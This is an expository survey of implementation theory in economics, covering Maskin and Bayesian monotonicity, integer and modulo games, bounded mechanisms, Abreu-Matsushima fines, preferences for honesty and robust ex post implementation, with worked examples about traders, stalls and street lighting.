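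No veto power is sufficient but not necessary, and an example of Maskin's shows how the mechanism can fail without it. Under a rule for three voters, whichever of a and b a majority prefers is acceptable, and c is also acceptable if all three rank it first. This rule is monotonic, but it lets a single voter veto c. Suppose everyone announces a, together with a profile in which voter 3 ranks b first, a second and c last. Rule 2 then allows voter 3 to ask for c. If voter 3 really ranks b first, c second and a last, while the other two rank c first, voter 3 will ask for c and nobody will want to prevent it. So c wins in equilibrium, although it is not acceptable. The designer can fix this by refusing voter 3's request for c after that announcement. In 1990, John Moore and Rafael Repullo found the exact condition for Nash implementation, which amounts to requiring that the objections left after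 such refusals are still enough.

### When agents can lie about what only they know

With private information, an agent may be the only person who knows their own type, so the designer can no longer check it against the others' reports. The classical theory assigns one belief to each payoff type, so θᵢ can stand for agent i's whole type, and it assumes that the designer knows these beliefs. By the revelation principle, partial implementation now requires *incentive compatibility*, which means that truth-telling must be a Bayesian equilibrium of the direct mechanism for f.

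A *deception* α is a rule by which types misreport, with αᵢ(θᵢ) the type that agent i claims to be when their type is θᵢ. If everyone follows α in the direct mechanism, the outcome is f(α(θ)) instead of f(θ). To block the deception, the designer can let some agent i replace f with another rule y, which assigns an outcome to each combination of the other agents' reports. *Bayesian monotonicity* requires that, for every α that leads to a wrong outcome at some profile, there are an agent i, a type θᵢ and a rule y such that

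Eᵢ[uᵢ(y(α₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)), θ) | θᵢ] > Eᵢ[uᵢ(f(α(θ)), θ) | θᵢ],

and, for every type θᵢ′ of the same agent,

Eᵢ[uᵢ(f(θ), θ) | θᵢ′] ≥ Eᵢ[uᵢ(y(θ₋ᵢ), θ) | θᵢ′].

The first inequality means that type θᵢ gains by objecting when the agents follow the deception. The second means that no type of agent i gains by making the same objection when everyone is honest. The second inequality has to hold for every type because the designer does not know which type is objecting, or whether the agents are following a deception.

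The proof that full implementation requires this condition resembles Maskin's. Suppose a mechanism fully implements f, and let σ be one of its equilibria. Let each type θᵢ send the message that σ prescribes for αᵢ(θᵢ). The outcome is then f(α(θ)), which differs from f(θ) for some θ, so these strategies cannot be an equilibrium. Some type θᵢ must therefore gain by sending a different message mᵢ. Define y(θ₋ᵢ) as the outcome when i sends mᵢ and the others follow σ. The first inequality holds because θᵢ gains by sending mᵢ. The second holds because no type of agent i could have gained by sending mᵢ in the original equilibrium.

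Palfrey illustrates such an objection with a social choice function that Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson studied. Two agents each have two equally likely types, and the desired outcomes are as follows.

| | Second agent is type 1 | Second agent is type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent is type 1 | a | b |
| First agent is type 2 | c | b |

The first agent values outcomes a, b and c at 2, 1 and 0 if it is type 1, and at 0, 4 and 9 if it is type 2. Honesty is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but so is both agents always claiming to be type 2, which always yields b. Palfrey's solution lets the first agent accuse the second of lying. If it does, the designer reverses the second agent's report before applying f.

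If the second agent always claims type 2, a first agent of type 1 who reports their own type truthfully and makes the accusation gets a, worth 2, instead of b, worth 1. If the second agent is honest, the accusation swaps two equally likely outcomes, a and b, so the first agent gets 1.5 on average, the same as under f. A first agent of type 2 who sent this message to an honest partner would get 2 on average instead of 6.5. Both inequalities hold, so the objection rules out the deception as an equilibrium, while honesty remains one.

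### From Postlewaite and Schmeidler to Jackson

Three pieces of work turned this necessary condition into an almost complete answer for *economic environments*, in which, roughly, the agents always disagree about who should get more. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (1986) first proved, in *Implementation in differential information economies*, that Bayesian monotonicity suffices for a single social choice function if there are at least three agents and any one agent's information can be worked out by pooling the others'. The designer can then check each report against the rest.

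Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava dropped this assumption in a 1989 paper and allowed for information that only one agent has. Their proof of sufficiency needed more than ordinary incentive compatibility, which left a gap between their necessary and sufficient conditions.

Jackson's *Bayesian Implementation* (1991) closed the gap by using the slightly stronger definition of Bayesian monotonicity given above. It also widened the class of economic environments to include those where agents care about what others receive. In these environments, with at least three agents, some mechanism fully implements f in Bayesian equilibrium if and only if f is incentive compatible and Bayesian monotonic. If the designer would accept any of several social choice functions, the set of acceptable functions must also satisfy *closure*. When it is always common knowledge which of two groups of type profiles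 contains the true one, closure requires the designer to also accept using one acceptable function in the first group and another in the second.

The mechanism behind the theorem adapts Maskin's three rules. In Palfrey's version, each agent reports a type and may add either an objection y or a positive number. If nobody adds anything, the designer applies f to the reported types. If only one agent objects, the designer uses y, provided it satisfies the second inequality for every type of that agent. If two or more agents add something, the one with the highest number gets everything. Incentive compatibility keeps honest agents from misreporting, and Bayesian monotonicity ensures that some agent can object to any harmful deception.

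Jackson proved that, outside economic environments, incentive compatibility, closure, and a condition combining Bayesian monotonicity with no veto power are together sufficient for implementation. He also gave an example in which Bayesian monotonicity and no veto power hold separately but implementation fails. Under private information, the same strategies can produce agreement at some type profiles and conflict at others, so a designer cannot handle agreement and conflict separately, as Maskin did.

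### Why majority rule fails

Even dominant-strategy incentive compatibility does not guarantee Bayesian monotonicity. Palfrey and Srivastava (1989), in *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information*, show this with a vote between two options, a and b. Each of three voters independently prefers b with probability q, and gets 1 if their preferred option wins and 0 otherwise. The designer wants the majority's choice. Honest voting is a dominant strategy in the direct mechanism, because voting for one's preferred option can only help it.

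Let q be 0.8, and consider the deception in which everyone claims to prefer b. Option b then always wins, which is wrong whenever a majority prefers a. Only a voter who prefers a would want to object, and since the others both report b, the objection must produce a after two reports of b. If the others are honest, they both prefer b with probability 0.8² = 0.64, so majority rule gives this voter a with probability 0.36. Objecting would produce a with probability at least 0.64. The voter would therefore object even when nobody was lying, and the second inequality fails.

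Any mechanism that yields majority rule in one Bayesian equilibrium thus has another equilibrium in which b always wins. The same argument works whenever q² is above one half. If q were 0.6, an objection that produced a only when both other voters reported b would be worth 0.36 to an a-supporter facing honest voters, less than the 0.64 they get from majority rule. A b-supporter would not want to make it either, so the designer could use it to defeat the deception. Whether the designer can rule out this lie therefore depends on how likely voters think it is that the others prefer b.

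Ruling out dominated strategies would remove this bad equilibrium from the direct mechanism. Palfrey and Srivastava prove that with private values, three or more agents and some mild restrictions on preferences, a designer can make any incentive compatible f the only equilibrium outcome if agents never use weakly dominated strategies. But this result does not extend to a version of the vote with interdependent values, where all three voters want whichever option suits the majority of types. In that version, any mechanism with an undominated equilibrium that yields the right choice also has an undominated equilibrium in which b always wins.

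In some settings Bayesian monotonicity rules out every social choice function that responds to the agents' information. *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003) describes an example with four consumers, who have a dollar each, and three states of the world. Two consumers always know the state. The other two recognise the first state but cannot tell the second from the third, and they disagree about which is more likely, so they would both expect to gain from a bet. The designer can satisfy incentive compatibility by taking everyone's money if the two informed consumers contradict each other.

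If all four always act as if the first state had occurred, their reports never vary, so any objection leads to one fixed division of the money. A consumer gains from objecting only if this division gives them more than f does in the first state. But then they would also want to object when the first state had really occurred and everyone was honest. No objection can therefore be worth making under this deception but not under honest reporting, so the designer can fully implement only functions that divide the money in the same way in all three states. The bet cannot be fully implemented, even though it is easy to implement partially.

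### What the designer needs to know

The obstacle is much smaller when agents can make payments and the designer can use lotteries. Maskin and Sjostrom cite a result by Hitoshi Matsushima that Bayesian monotonicity is then very weak, provided each agent's utility is the value of the decision plus money. The vote between a and b suggests why. Suppose a voter can object, which makes a win, but must pay a fine of 2 unless both of the others report b. If everyone claims to prefer b, an a-supporter who objects gets a and pays nothing. If the others are honest, the a-supporter pays the fine with probability 0.36, so objecting is worth 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, less than the 0.36 they get from majority rule. Without the fine, they would object even when the others are honest, so the objection would be unusable. A b-supporter would only lose by objecting.

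When beliefs are fixed and known, partial implementation requires incentive compatibility. In economic environments with at least three agents, full implementation requires both incentive compatibility and Bayesian monotonicity. If the agents in these environments know one another's types, partial implementation requires no conditions, and full implementation requires Maskin monotonicity.

These answers depend on the designer knowing the voters' beliefs. If the voters thought b-supporters made up 90 percent of the population rather than 80, the fine of 2 would be too small. An a-supporter facing honest voters would get 0.62 on average by objecting and only 0.19 from majority rule, so honesty would no longer be an equilibrium. Deterring that objection would take a fine of about 4.3. A designer who does not know the voters' beliefs needs objections that work whatever those beliefs are, which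 is what Bergemann and Morris's robust monotonicity requires.

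## Jackson's objection to integer games, and bounded mechanisms

Maskin's canonical mechanism and Jackson's counterpart for private information rely on an integer game, in which whoever names the highest number wins. The game has no equilibrium when the agents want different outcomes, because every loser could have won by naming a higher number. Suppose three traders play it for a prize of 9,000 euros. A trader who thinks the others might name any number, however high, has no best reply, because 1,000 is better than 999 and 1,001 is better still.

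The proofs show that no equilibrium involves the integer game, but we can infer little from this about how people would play. Real traders have to write down some number, and a trader who thinks they have a good chance of winning the 9,000 euros may prefer the contest to the outcome the town intended. When a game has no equilibrium, the theory makes no prediction about it, which is different from predicting that people will avoid it.

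The argument also fails if the numbers have an upper limit. If the form has room only for numbers up to 100, and the town settles ties by lot, all three traders writing 100 is an equilibrium. Some theorists use a finite substitute called a *modulo game*. Each trader names 0, 1 or 2, and the remainder when the sum is divided by three determines the winner. A loser could always have won by naming a different number, so no fixed choice of numbers is an equilibrium. But if all three choose at random, each wins a third of the time whichever number they name, so random choice is an equilibrium in which each gets 3,000 euros on average. Proofs that rely on modulo games therefore have to exclude *mixed strategies*, in which agents choose their messages at random.

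### Endless chains

Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, examined how much of what a designer can achieve depends on such devices. He assumed only that agents avoid weakly dominated messages, which is less than equilibrium assumes. A message is *weakly dominated* for a given type if some other message is never worse for that type and is better against some messages of the others. The designer wants the right outcome whichever undominated messages agents send. With private values, the set of undominated messages does not depend on agents' beliefs.

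Jackson found that if preferences satisfy a basic condition, a designer can implement any social choice rule in undominated strategies. *Implementation in Undominated Strategies via Bounded Mechanisms* (Sen, 2021) presents an example of Jackson's that shows how strange this result is. There are two options, a and b. The first agent privately prefers one of them, and the second agent always prefers a. The designer wants to pick whichever option the first agent likes *less*. In the direct mechanism, lying is a dominant strategy for the first agent. But the designer can instead use the following mechanism, where j and k are any positive whole numbers.

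| First agent's message | Second agent sends X | Second agent sends Pⱼ | Second agent sends Qⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | b | a | a |
| Uₖ | b | b if j < k, otherwise a | b |
| B | a | b | b |
| Vₖ | a | a | a if j ≤ k, otherwise b |

Suppose the first agent prefers a. Message V₂ gives a whenever V₁ does, and also against Q₂, so V₂ dominates V₁. Likewise, V₃ dominates V₂, and so on without end. V₁ dominates B, and A dominates every Uₖ. Nothing dominates A, because no other message gives a against every Pⱼ and every Qⱼ. So A is this agent's only undominated message, and by similar reasoning, B is the only one for an agent who prefers b. The second agent's only undominated message is X, because no other message gives a against B. The first agent therefore always gets the option they like less, as the designer wanted.

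Sen calls this a "crazy mechanism", and it is hard to believe that anyone would play this way. If the second agent sends X, a first agent who prefers a could get it by sending any V. Yet each V is ruled out only because the next one is slightly better, which leaves the first agent with A, and A always gives b.

### What boundedness rules out

Jackson proposed excluding such chains by requiring mechanisms to be *bounded*, meaning that whenever a message is dominated for some type, an undominated message dominates it. Every finite mechanism is bounded, because a chain of ever better messages must end. Some infinite mechanisms are bounded too, such as a second-price auction with private values, where a bidder can bid any amount but the truthful bid dominates all the others.

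If a bounded mechanism implements a social choice function f in undominated strategies, f must be *strategy-proof*, meaning that truth-telling is a dominant strategy in the direct mechanism. To prove this, let every agent send an undominated message when the types are θ, so that the outcome is f(θ). Now change agent i's type to θᵢ′ and keep the others' types and messages the same. There are two cases:

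- If agent i's old message is still undominated, the outcome f(θ) must also be the right one for the new types.
- If it is dominated, boundedness supplies an undominated message that dominates it. Sending this message gives f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), which type θᵢ′ likes at least as much as f(θ).

Either way, type θᵢ′ gains nothing by pretending to be θᵢ.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that if voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, the only strategy-proof single-winner voting rules are dictatorial. So a designer who could implement every voting rule with endless chains can implement no single-winner rule except dictatorship once those chains are ruled out.

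The choice of which mechanisms to allow also matters for Bayesian equilibrium. Carroll (2014), in *A Complexity Result for Undominated-Strategy Implementation*, cites an example by Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen with two agents, two types each and two outcomes. A designer can fully implement the function in their example, but only with an infinite mechanism. So whether the function can be implemented fully or only partially depends on which mechanisms we allow, as well as on the agents' preferences and beliefs.

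Jackson gave a related example for Nash equilibrium. Agent 1 always ranks a first and b second, with c and d tied for last. Agent 2 ranks the outcomes a, b, d, c in the first state, and b, a, then c and d tied in the second. The designer wants a in the first state and c in the second. This function is Maskin monotonic because agent 2 comes to prefer b to a when the state changes from the first to the second, and d to c when it changes back. But no finite mechanism can fully implement it if we count mixed-strategy equilibria.

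To see why, suppose a finite mechanism has an equilibrium that gives a in the first state. We delete any message that leaves the other agent no way to obtain a or b, and repeat until there are no more to delete. The messages that give a in the first state remain. The smaller game is finite, so it has an equilibrium in the second state, perhaps a mixed one. Both agents prefer a and b to c and d, so a or b must sometimes occur in that equilibrium. Otherwise, either agent could gain by switching to a message that sometimes yields one of them. The deleted messages would produce only c or d, so no agent would gain by switching to them if they were restored. The original mechanism therefore has an equilibrium in which the outcome is not always c. This argument could fail for an infinite mechanism only because the smaller game might have no equilibrium.

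### Accepting more than one outcome

The proof of strategy-proofness used the fact that f picks a single outcome. When a designer would accept several outcomes, Jackson's weaker condition, *strategy-resistance*, applies. It requires that for each outcome an agent could reach by misreporting, some acceptable outcome under the true report is at least as good for that agent.

In 1991, Tilman Börgers asked whether a designer could implement the *Pareto correspondence*, which accepts any outcome unless another is better for everyone. Compromises, which are acceptable outcomes that nobody ranks first, make this difficult. To discourage agents from lying about their rankings, the designer seems to need a message that can secure an agent's favourite outcome, but that message may dominate the messages that lead to compromises. Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation in undominated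 strategies by bounded mechanisms*, showed that bounded mechanisms can still implement the whole correspondence. As Sen explains, these mechanisms give agents both kinds of message and use a modulo game to make the compromising message sometimes do strictly better. The modulo game is harmless here because the designer accepts every outcome that undominated messages can produce.

Sen's slides also describe later work on auctions. If two traders value a stall at 20 and 30, a finite mechanism can ensure that the trader who values it at 30 gets it and pays either 20, as in a second-price auction, or the full 30. The seller never earns less than in the second-price auction and may earn more. But the price depends on how the traders behave, and the theory does not predict how often it will be 30.

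Finite mechanisms may also need to be very large. Carroll proves that, for any number M, there is a rule for two agents with two types each that a finite mechanism can implement in undominated strategies, but only if each agent has at least M messages. We can't use the revelation principle to reduce the number of messages, because deleting an unused message for one agent can make a bad message undominated for the other.

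### Equilibrium without dominated messages

Another approach keeps Nash equilibrium but assumes that agents also avoid weakly dominated messages. Palfrey and Srivastava (1991), in *Nash Implementation Using Undominated Strategies*, found that this "mild refinement" greatly enlarges the set of rules a designer can implement. For example, the town's rule for leasing the stall violates Maskin monotonicity, but the second-price auction fully implements it once traders avoid dominated bids.

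Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava (1994), in *Undominated Nash Implementation in Bounded Mechanisms*, showed that such results do not need endless chains of dominated messages. Their conditions for implementation with bounded mechanisms hold in virtually all economic environments. They also give a simple mechanism for economic settings, in which repeatedly deleting weakly dominated messages leads to the same outcomes as undominated Nash equilibrium.

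Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, object to relying on repeated weak dominance, partly because the order of deletion can matter. In the 1994 mechanism, some lies are dominated only because an opponent might send a message that is itself dominated. If we delete the opponent's dominated messages first, those lies survive.

The other objection is that agents who know which strategies survive the deletions may have no reason to play them. In the second-price auction, suppose the first trader, whose value is 20, is sure that the second will bid 30. The first trader then gets nothing from a bid of 0, 10 or 20, and so has no self-interested reason to choose 20, even though the town's revenue depends on that bid. Kartik and colleagues show that this weakness affects every mechanism that uses repeated weak dominance to implement a function violating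 a close relative of Maskin monotonicity.

### Many small fines

In 1992, Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima proposed a finite mechanism that relies on *strict* dominance, where one message is better for a player than another whatever the other players send. Its central device is a large number of small fines.

Three traders share a market hall, and all know whether the season is busy or quiet. The town wants to charge more rent in a busy season, but each trader would save 1,000 euros by paying the quiet-season rent instead. The traders also want longer opening hours in a busy season and shorter ones in a quiet season.

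1. Each trader names the season on a form. With a probability of 1 percent, the town draws one form and sets the opening hours that suit the season named there. The form has no other effect on its author's payoff, so honesty is strictly better than lying.
2. Each trader also names the season on 100 numbered ballots. The town draws one number at random and sets the rent according to the majority on the ballots with that number.
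3. The town checks each trader's ballots against another trader's form. A trader pays a cent for each ballot that contradicts the form, and 11 euros if nobody contradicted it on an earlier ballot.

Suppose the season is busy and the forms are honest. A lie on ballot 1 affects the rent with a probability of at most 1 percent, so a trader gains at most 10 euros from it. If another trader also lies on ballot 1, switching to the truth saves the fine of 11 euros. If nobody else lies on it, the two honest traders outvote the liar, who pays a cent without changing the result. Honesty on ballot 1 is therefore strictly better in both cases. Once the traders rule out lies on ballot 1, the same argument applies to ballot 2, and so on to ballot 100.

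No trader can pay more than 12 euros, whereas with a single ballot the fine would have to exceed 1,000 euros. More ballots would allow even smaller fines. Because the forms occasionally determine the hours, the town gets its full plan only with high probability, which is called *virtual implementation*. Abreu and Matsushima achieved exact implementation in 1994, but with weak rather than strict dominance.

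Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, objected that repeated deletion is a controversial guide to behaviour in games like these. The market hall example suggests why. If all three traders apply the argument to only five ballots and lie on the other 95, the town charges the low rent with 95 percent probability. Each trader gains 950 euros on average and pays about 12 euros in fines. They lose this gain only if they apply the argument to all 100 ballots, and none of them benefits from doing so.

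Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A Response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, replied that conventional decision theory accepts iterative reasoning, and that the known paradoxes about common knowledge of rationality do not apply because the agents in their mechanism all move at once. When players move in turn, one may see an opponent do something the theory rules out, and then has to make sense of it. In the market hall, no trader sees another's ballots before filling in their own. This answers the charge of paradox, but it does not show that people will reason through a hundred steps, and smaller fines require more steps. Experimenters have since tested the mechanism on people.

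### A slight preference for honesty

Kartik and colleagues need only two steps, because they assume that an agent prefers to tell the truth when lying brings no material gain. They mention a court that wants a defendant to pay a plaintiff for damage whose size both of them know. Whatever the damage was, the plaintiff wants more money and the defendant wants to pay less. Because their preferences do not vary with the damage, standard mechanisms cannot make the payment depend on it.

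Suppose the damage is either 10,000 or 30,000 euros. Both parties report it, and the defendant pays what the plaintiff reports. If the reports differ, the plaintiff also pays the court a fine of 25,000. The defendant gets a small satisfaction, ε, from being honest. When the true damage is 10,000, the payoffs in thousands are as follows, with the plaintiff's first.

| | Defendant reports 10 | Defendant reports 30 |
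|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff reports 10 | 10, −10 + ε | −15, −10 |
| Plaintiff reports 30 | 5, −30 + ε | 30, −30 |

The defendant's report does not affect what the defendant pays, so honesty strictly dominates lying. A plaintiff who expects an honest defendant gets 10 by telling the truth and 5 by exaggerating. Two rounds of deletion therefore leave only truth-telling by both.

The general theorem covers any social choice function if there is *separable punishment*, meaning the designer can replace each desired outcome with one that is worse for one agent but makes no difference to another agent who has a preference for honesty. Large enough fines satisfy this condition, as does confiscating one agent's goods in an exchange economy.

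Some evidence supports the assumption about honesty. Mukherjee, Muto and Ramaekers (2017), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies with Partially Honest Agents*, cite experiments by Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik in which people either never lied or lied only when they preferred the outcome of the lie. But the mechanism depends heavily on a small ε. If the damage was 30,000, the defendant could threaten to report 10,000 regardless. A plaintiff who believed the threat would also report 10,000, to receive 10,000 instead of 5,000, and the defendant would save 20,000. The threat is less than credible only because the defendant slightly dislikes lying. A defendant who enjoyed seeing the plaintiff fined might carry it out anyway.

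### Maskin's theorem without integers

Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022) return to Maskin's original problem of full implementation in Nash equilibrium in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*. They allow lotteries and fines, and assume that each agent's utility is the value they place on the decision plus their money. A finite mechanism can then fully implement a social choice function, even when agents can play mixed strategies, if and only if the function is Maskin monotonic. Two agents are enough, and nobody pays a fine in equilibrium.

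Each agent reports their own type and, separately, the types of all the agents. The designer draws two agents at random and applies f if their full reports agree and the second agent does not object through their own-type report. In the earlier example, the stall is worth either 30 or 10 to the first trader. If the full reports falsely give 30, that trader can object by reporting 10 as their own type, and the designer then normally leaves the stall empty. After a disagreement or an objection, there is also a small chance that the designer uses the own-type reports to choose between lotteries that make honesty strictly best. Agents whose full reports contradict each other face fines that depend on the own-type reports.

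This arrangement replaces the integer game with a chain of inferences. Suppose that in some equilibrium the agents sometimes disagree or object:

- Their own-type reports then affect the outcome, so they report their own types honestly.
- The fines make it worthwhile for each agent's full report to match the others' honest own-type reports, so the full reports are honest too.
- Honest full reports agree with one another and give nobody grounds to object, which contradicts the starting assumption.

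Therefore, in every equilibrium, all the full reports agree and nobody objects. If these reports led to a wrong outcome, monotonicity would give some agent a profitable objection, so the outcome must be right.

With three or more agents, the fines can be as small as the designer likes, provided the function is monotonic even when objectors cannot ask for money. In Jackson's two-agent example, finite mechanisms fail without payments but succeed once the designer can threaten arbitrarily small fines. Small fines are enough there because outcome c is at the bottom of both agents' rankings in both states, so it can serve as a punishment when they disagree.

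## Robust partial implementation: truth as a best reply whatever the beliefs

Most of the finite mechanisms above work because the agents know one another's types and the designer knows that they do. A designer who cannot assume anything about beliefs needs a social choice function that can be implemented whatever the agents believe. In *Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris proved that a social choice function can be partially implemented on every type space if and only if it is ex post incentive compatible.

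### The proof in both directions

Suppose first that f is ex post incentive compatible, and let the designer use the direct mechanism. Take any type space, and any type in it whose payoff type is θᵢ. If the others report honestly, then at every θ₋ᵢ

uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θ).

These inequalities also hold on average under any belief about θ₋ᵢ, so honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium and the outcome is f.

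For the other direction, suppose that f has a good equilibrium on every type space. Pick an agent i, two payoff types θᵢ and θᵢ′, and a profile θ₋ᵢ of the others' payoff types. Consider a type space in which each of the others has a single type, with payoff types θ₋ᵢ, and agent i has two types, t with payoff type θᵢ and t′ with payoff type θᵢ′. Agent i is then certain of the others' types. Some mechanism has an equilibrium that gives f on this type space. In that equilibrium, t could send the message meant for t′ and obtain f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ). Since t does not gain by this, the inequality above holds at θ₋ᵢ. The same argument applies to every agent, pair of payoff types and profile, so f is ex post incentive compatible.

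The first half of the proof uses one direct mechanism for all type spaces, while the second half allows a different mechanism for each. Tailoring the mechanism to beliefs therefore does not expand what a designer can achieve on every type space. Requiring a common prior would not help either, because the small type spaces have one (for example, equal probability on t and t′).

Under one possible rule, the trader with the higher value wins the stall and pays half of that value. The first-price auction produced this outcome in equilibrium for one particular belief. But a trader with a value of 100 who is certain that the rival's value is 20 would rather report 21 and pay 10.50 than report 100 and pay 50. The rule therefore fails the condition, so no mechanism can implement it on every type space.

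With private values, the condition becomes dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, and John Ledyard had already proved a version of the theorem for that case in the late 1970s. Robustness can then severely restrict what can be implemented, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows for voting rules.

### Designers who would accept several outcomes

The theorem concerns social choice functions. The equivalence can fail if the designer would accept several outcomes, because the one that results may vary with beliefs. In *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, Bergemann and Morris (2009) recall an example of theirs with two agents and two payoff types each. The following case has the same number of agents and types.

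A town wants a trader to open a stall on its square this year if the trader is ready. It does not mind whether the stall is on the north or south side, but it must name a side and may not choose at random. Only the trader knows whether they are ready, and only a second trader knows which side will be busy. The first trader, if ready, gains 1 on the busy side, loses 1 on the quiet side, and gets 0 without a stall, but loses money on either side if unready. The second trader always wants the first to end up on the quiet side.

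The town can let the first trader choose between north, south and no stall. A ready trader picks the side more likely to be busy and expects a payoff of at least 0, whatever their belief, so the outcome is acceptable on every type space. Yet no single function that picks acceptable outcomes is ex post incentive compatible. Such a function would have to send a ready trader to the busy side, since a trader sent to the quiet side would claim to be unready. The second trader would then misreport where the crowds will go.

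Bergemann and Morris show that the equivalence holds again in *separable* environments, where the outcome has a common part and a private part for each agent. The common part may affect everyone, and the designer has exactly one target for it. Each agent's private part affects only that agent, and the designer may set it freely. A social choice function is the extreme case with no private parts. The leading example is a decision with unrestricted payments, where each agent's utility is the value of the decision plus money.

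Separable environments avoid this problem because no agent cares what the others pay, so the designer can construct each agent's ex post payments separately. For each agent i and each profile θ₋ᵢ of the others' payoff types, consider the type space in which all of i's payoff types are certain of θ₋ᵢ. The payments i makes in the good equilibrium on that type space make it optimal for i to report truthfully when the others' payoff types are θ₋ᵢ. Combining these payments across all θ₋ᵢ gives i's payment rule.

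The construction no longer works if the budget must balance, meaning that the agents' payments must add up to a fixed amount. Payments then cannot be set separately for each agent, and rules taken from different type spaces need not add up to that amount. Bergemann and Morris found that the equivalence fails in some problems of this kind, where a designer can balance the budget on every type space, but only with payments that depend on the agents' beliefs.

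### Paying for street lighting

Bergemann and Morris illustrate their results with a public good, which the remaining theory also needs. Suppose that I traders share a quantity x₀ of street lighting. Trader i's payoff type θᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and each unit of lighting is worth

hᵢ(θ) = θᵢ + γ·(sum of the others' types)

to trader i, where γ is zero or more. The cost of x₀ units is ½x₀². Trader i's utility is hᵢ(θ)x₀ + xᵢ, where xᵢ is the money the trader receives, which is negative if the trader pays.

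To find the efficient quantity, add up the traders' values. Each type counts once for its owner and γ times for each of the I − 1 others, so a unit of lighting is worth κ·(sum of all types) to the group, with κ = 1 + γ(I − 1). The planner wants to maximise κ·(sum of all types)·x₀ − ½x₀². Setting the derivative to zero gives

x₀ = κ·(sum of all types).

Now for the payments. Let S be the sum of the others' types, and suppose they report honestly while trader i reports r. The planner then provides κ(r + S) units. Raising r by a small amount buys κ times as much extra lighting, and trader i values each unit at θᵢ + γS. The planner wants the trader to stop at r = θᵢ. So for each small increase in the report, it charges what the extra lighting would be worth to a trader of type r, which is κ(r + γS) per unit of r. Adding up these charges from 0 to r gives κ(½r² + γrS), and an honest trader therefore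 receives

xᵢ = −κ(γθᵢS + ½θᵢ²).

These are the *generalized Vickrey–Clarke–Groves transfers*. In the original mechanism, which assumes private values, each agent pays for the loss their report causes everyone else. When γ = 0, trader i pays ½θᵢ², which is how much their report lowers the others' benefit net of the cost of the lighting.

With the payment included, the utility of a trader who reports r is

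κ[(θᵢ + γS)S + θᵢr − ½r²].

The terms that contain both γ and r cancel. The best report is r = θᵢ whatever S is, and misreporting by d lowers the trader's payoff by ½κd². Truth-telling is therefore an ex post equilibrium for every γ ≥ 0, and any lie makes a trader strictly worse off when the others are honest.

With three traders and γ = ¼, κ is 1.5. If their types are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the efficient quantity is 1.8.

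| | Trader 1 | Trader 2 | Trader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff type | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Value of one unit | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Payment | 0.405 | 0.240 | 0.105 |
| Utility | 0.945 | 0.840 | 0.705 |

If trader 1 reported 0.4 instead, the planner would provide only 1.5 units and charge 0.21, and trader 1's utility would fall to 0.915. A report of 0.8 would also reduce it to 0.915.

The payments add up to 0.75, but the lighting costs 1.62. The planner can also charge each trader an amount that depends only on the others' reports without affecting that trader's incentives. With three or more traders, these charges can exactly cover the missing 0.87, as well as the shortfall at every other type profile. With two traders, they can do so only if γ = 1. Otherwise, the shortfall contains a term in θ₁θ₂, which the extra charges cannot cover because neither can depend on both types.

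The planner needs no information about beliefs but must know γ. If γ were ½ and the planner used the payments designed for γ = ¼, trader 1's best reply to honest reports would be 0.75 instead of 0.6. Robustness in Bergemann and Morris's sense covers mistakes about agents' beliefs, but the designer must still know exactly how types determine preferences.

Truth is not a dominant strategy once γ is above zero. If the other two traders together understate their types by 0.2, trader 1's best reply is to overstate by 0.05, which moves the lighting back towards the level the traders' true types would justify. At any γ, the transfers make truth a best reply when the other traders are truthful, but when γ is large the mechanism also has bad equilibria.

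### When agents know more than one thing

In the lighting example, each trader's information is a single number. With richer information, ex post incentive compatibility becomes far harder to satisfy. Suppose trader A knows both A's own skill, a, and the quality of the stall's location, c. The stall is worth a + c to A and b + c to trader B, who knows only b. A should get the stall exactly when a is above b. Suppose b is 15. Once B has reported this, A in effect faces a single price for winning. If a = 16 and c = 0, A values the stall at 16 and should get it, so the price cannot be above 16. But if a = 10 and c = 20, A would pay 16 even though B should get the stall. No payments can separate A's skill from A's information about the location, because A's choices depend only on their sum. Sushil Bikhchandani (2006) describes the difficulty in similar terms, saying that one number cannot capture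 everything A knows that matters both to A and to the others.

The example rules out only the efficient rule. In *The Limits of ex Post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) proved a much stronger result for settings where signals are multidimensional, values are interdependent and agents can make payments. For generic valuations, the only deterministic functions that are ex post implementable are constant ones, which choose the same alternative whatever the agents know. "Generic" means that any exceptions depend on valuation functions with a special structure, which small changes would usually destroy.

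The proof concerns type profiles where the decision is about to switch from one alternative to another. Given the others' signals, agent i faces a fixed price for the switch, so i must be indifferent at these profiles. The same holds for every other agent, and all these indifference conditions must define the same set of profiles. This forces certain rates of information substitution (roughly, how much of one signal makes up for a loss of another) to be equal across agents. These equalities form a system of differential equations that generic valuations do not satisfy.

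How damaging this is depends on how often economic problems have special structure, and many do. Bergemann and Morris list several exceptions:

- In auctions and other problems without allocative externalities, agents care only about what they themselves receive. The town can lease the stall to A whenever A's value, calculated from both traders' reports, is at least 20, and otherwise leave it empty. B never gets the stall and so has no reason to misreport.
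- If all agents have the same interests, an efficient function is ex post incentive compatible however many things each of them knows.
- Péter Eső and Eric Maskin found another exception, where preferences have a separable structure.
- In a version of the public-good example with two goods and two-dimensional types, suitable transfers exist because the agents and the goods enter symmetrically.

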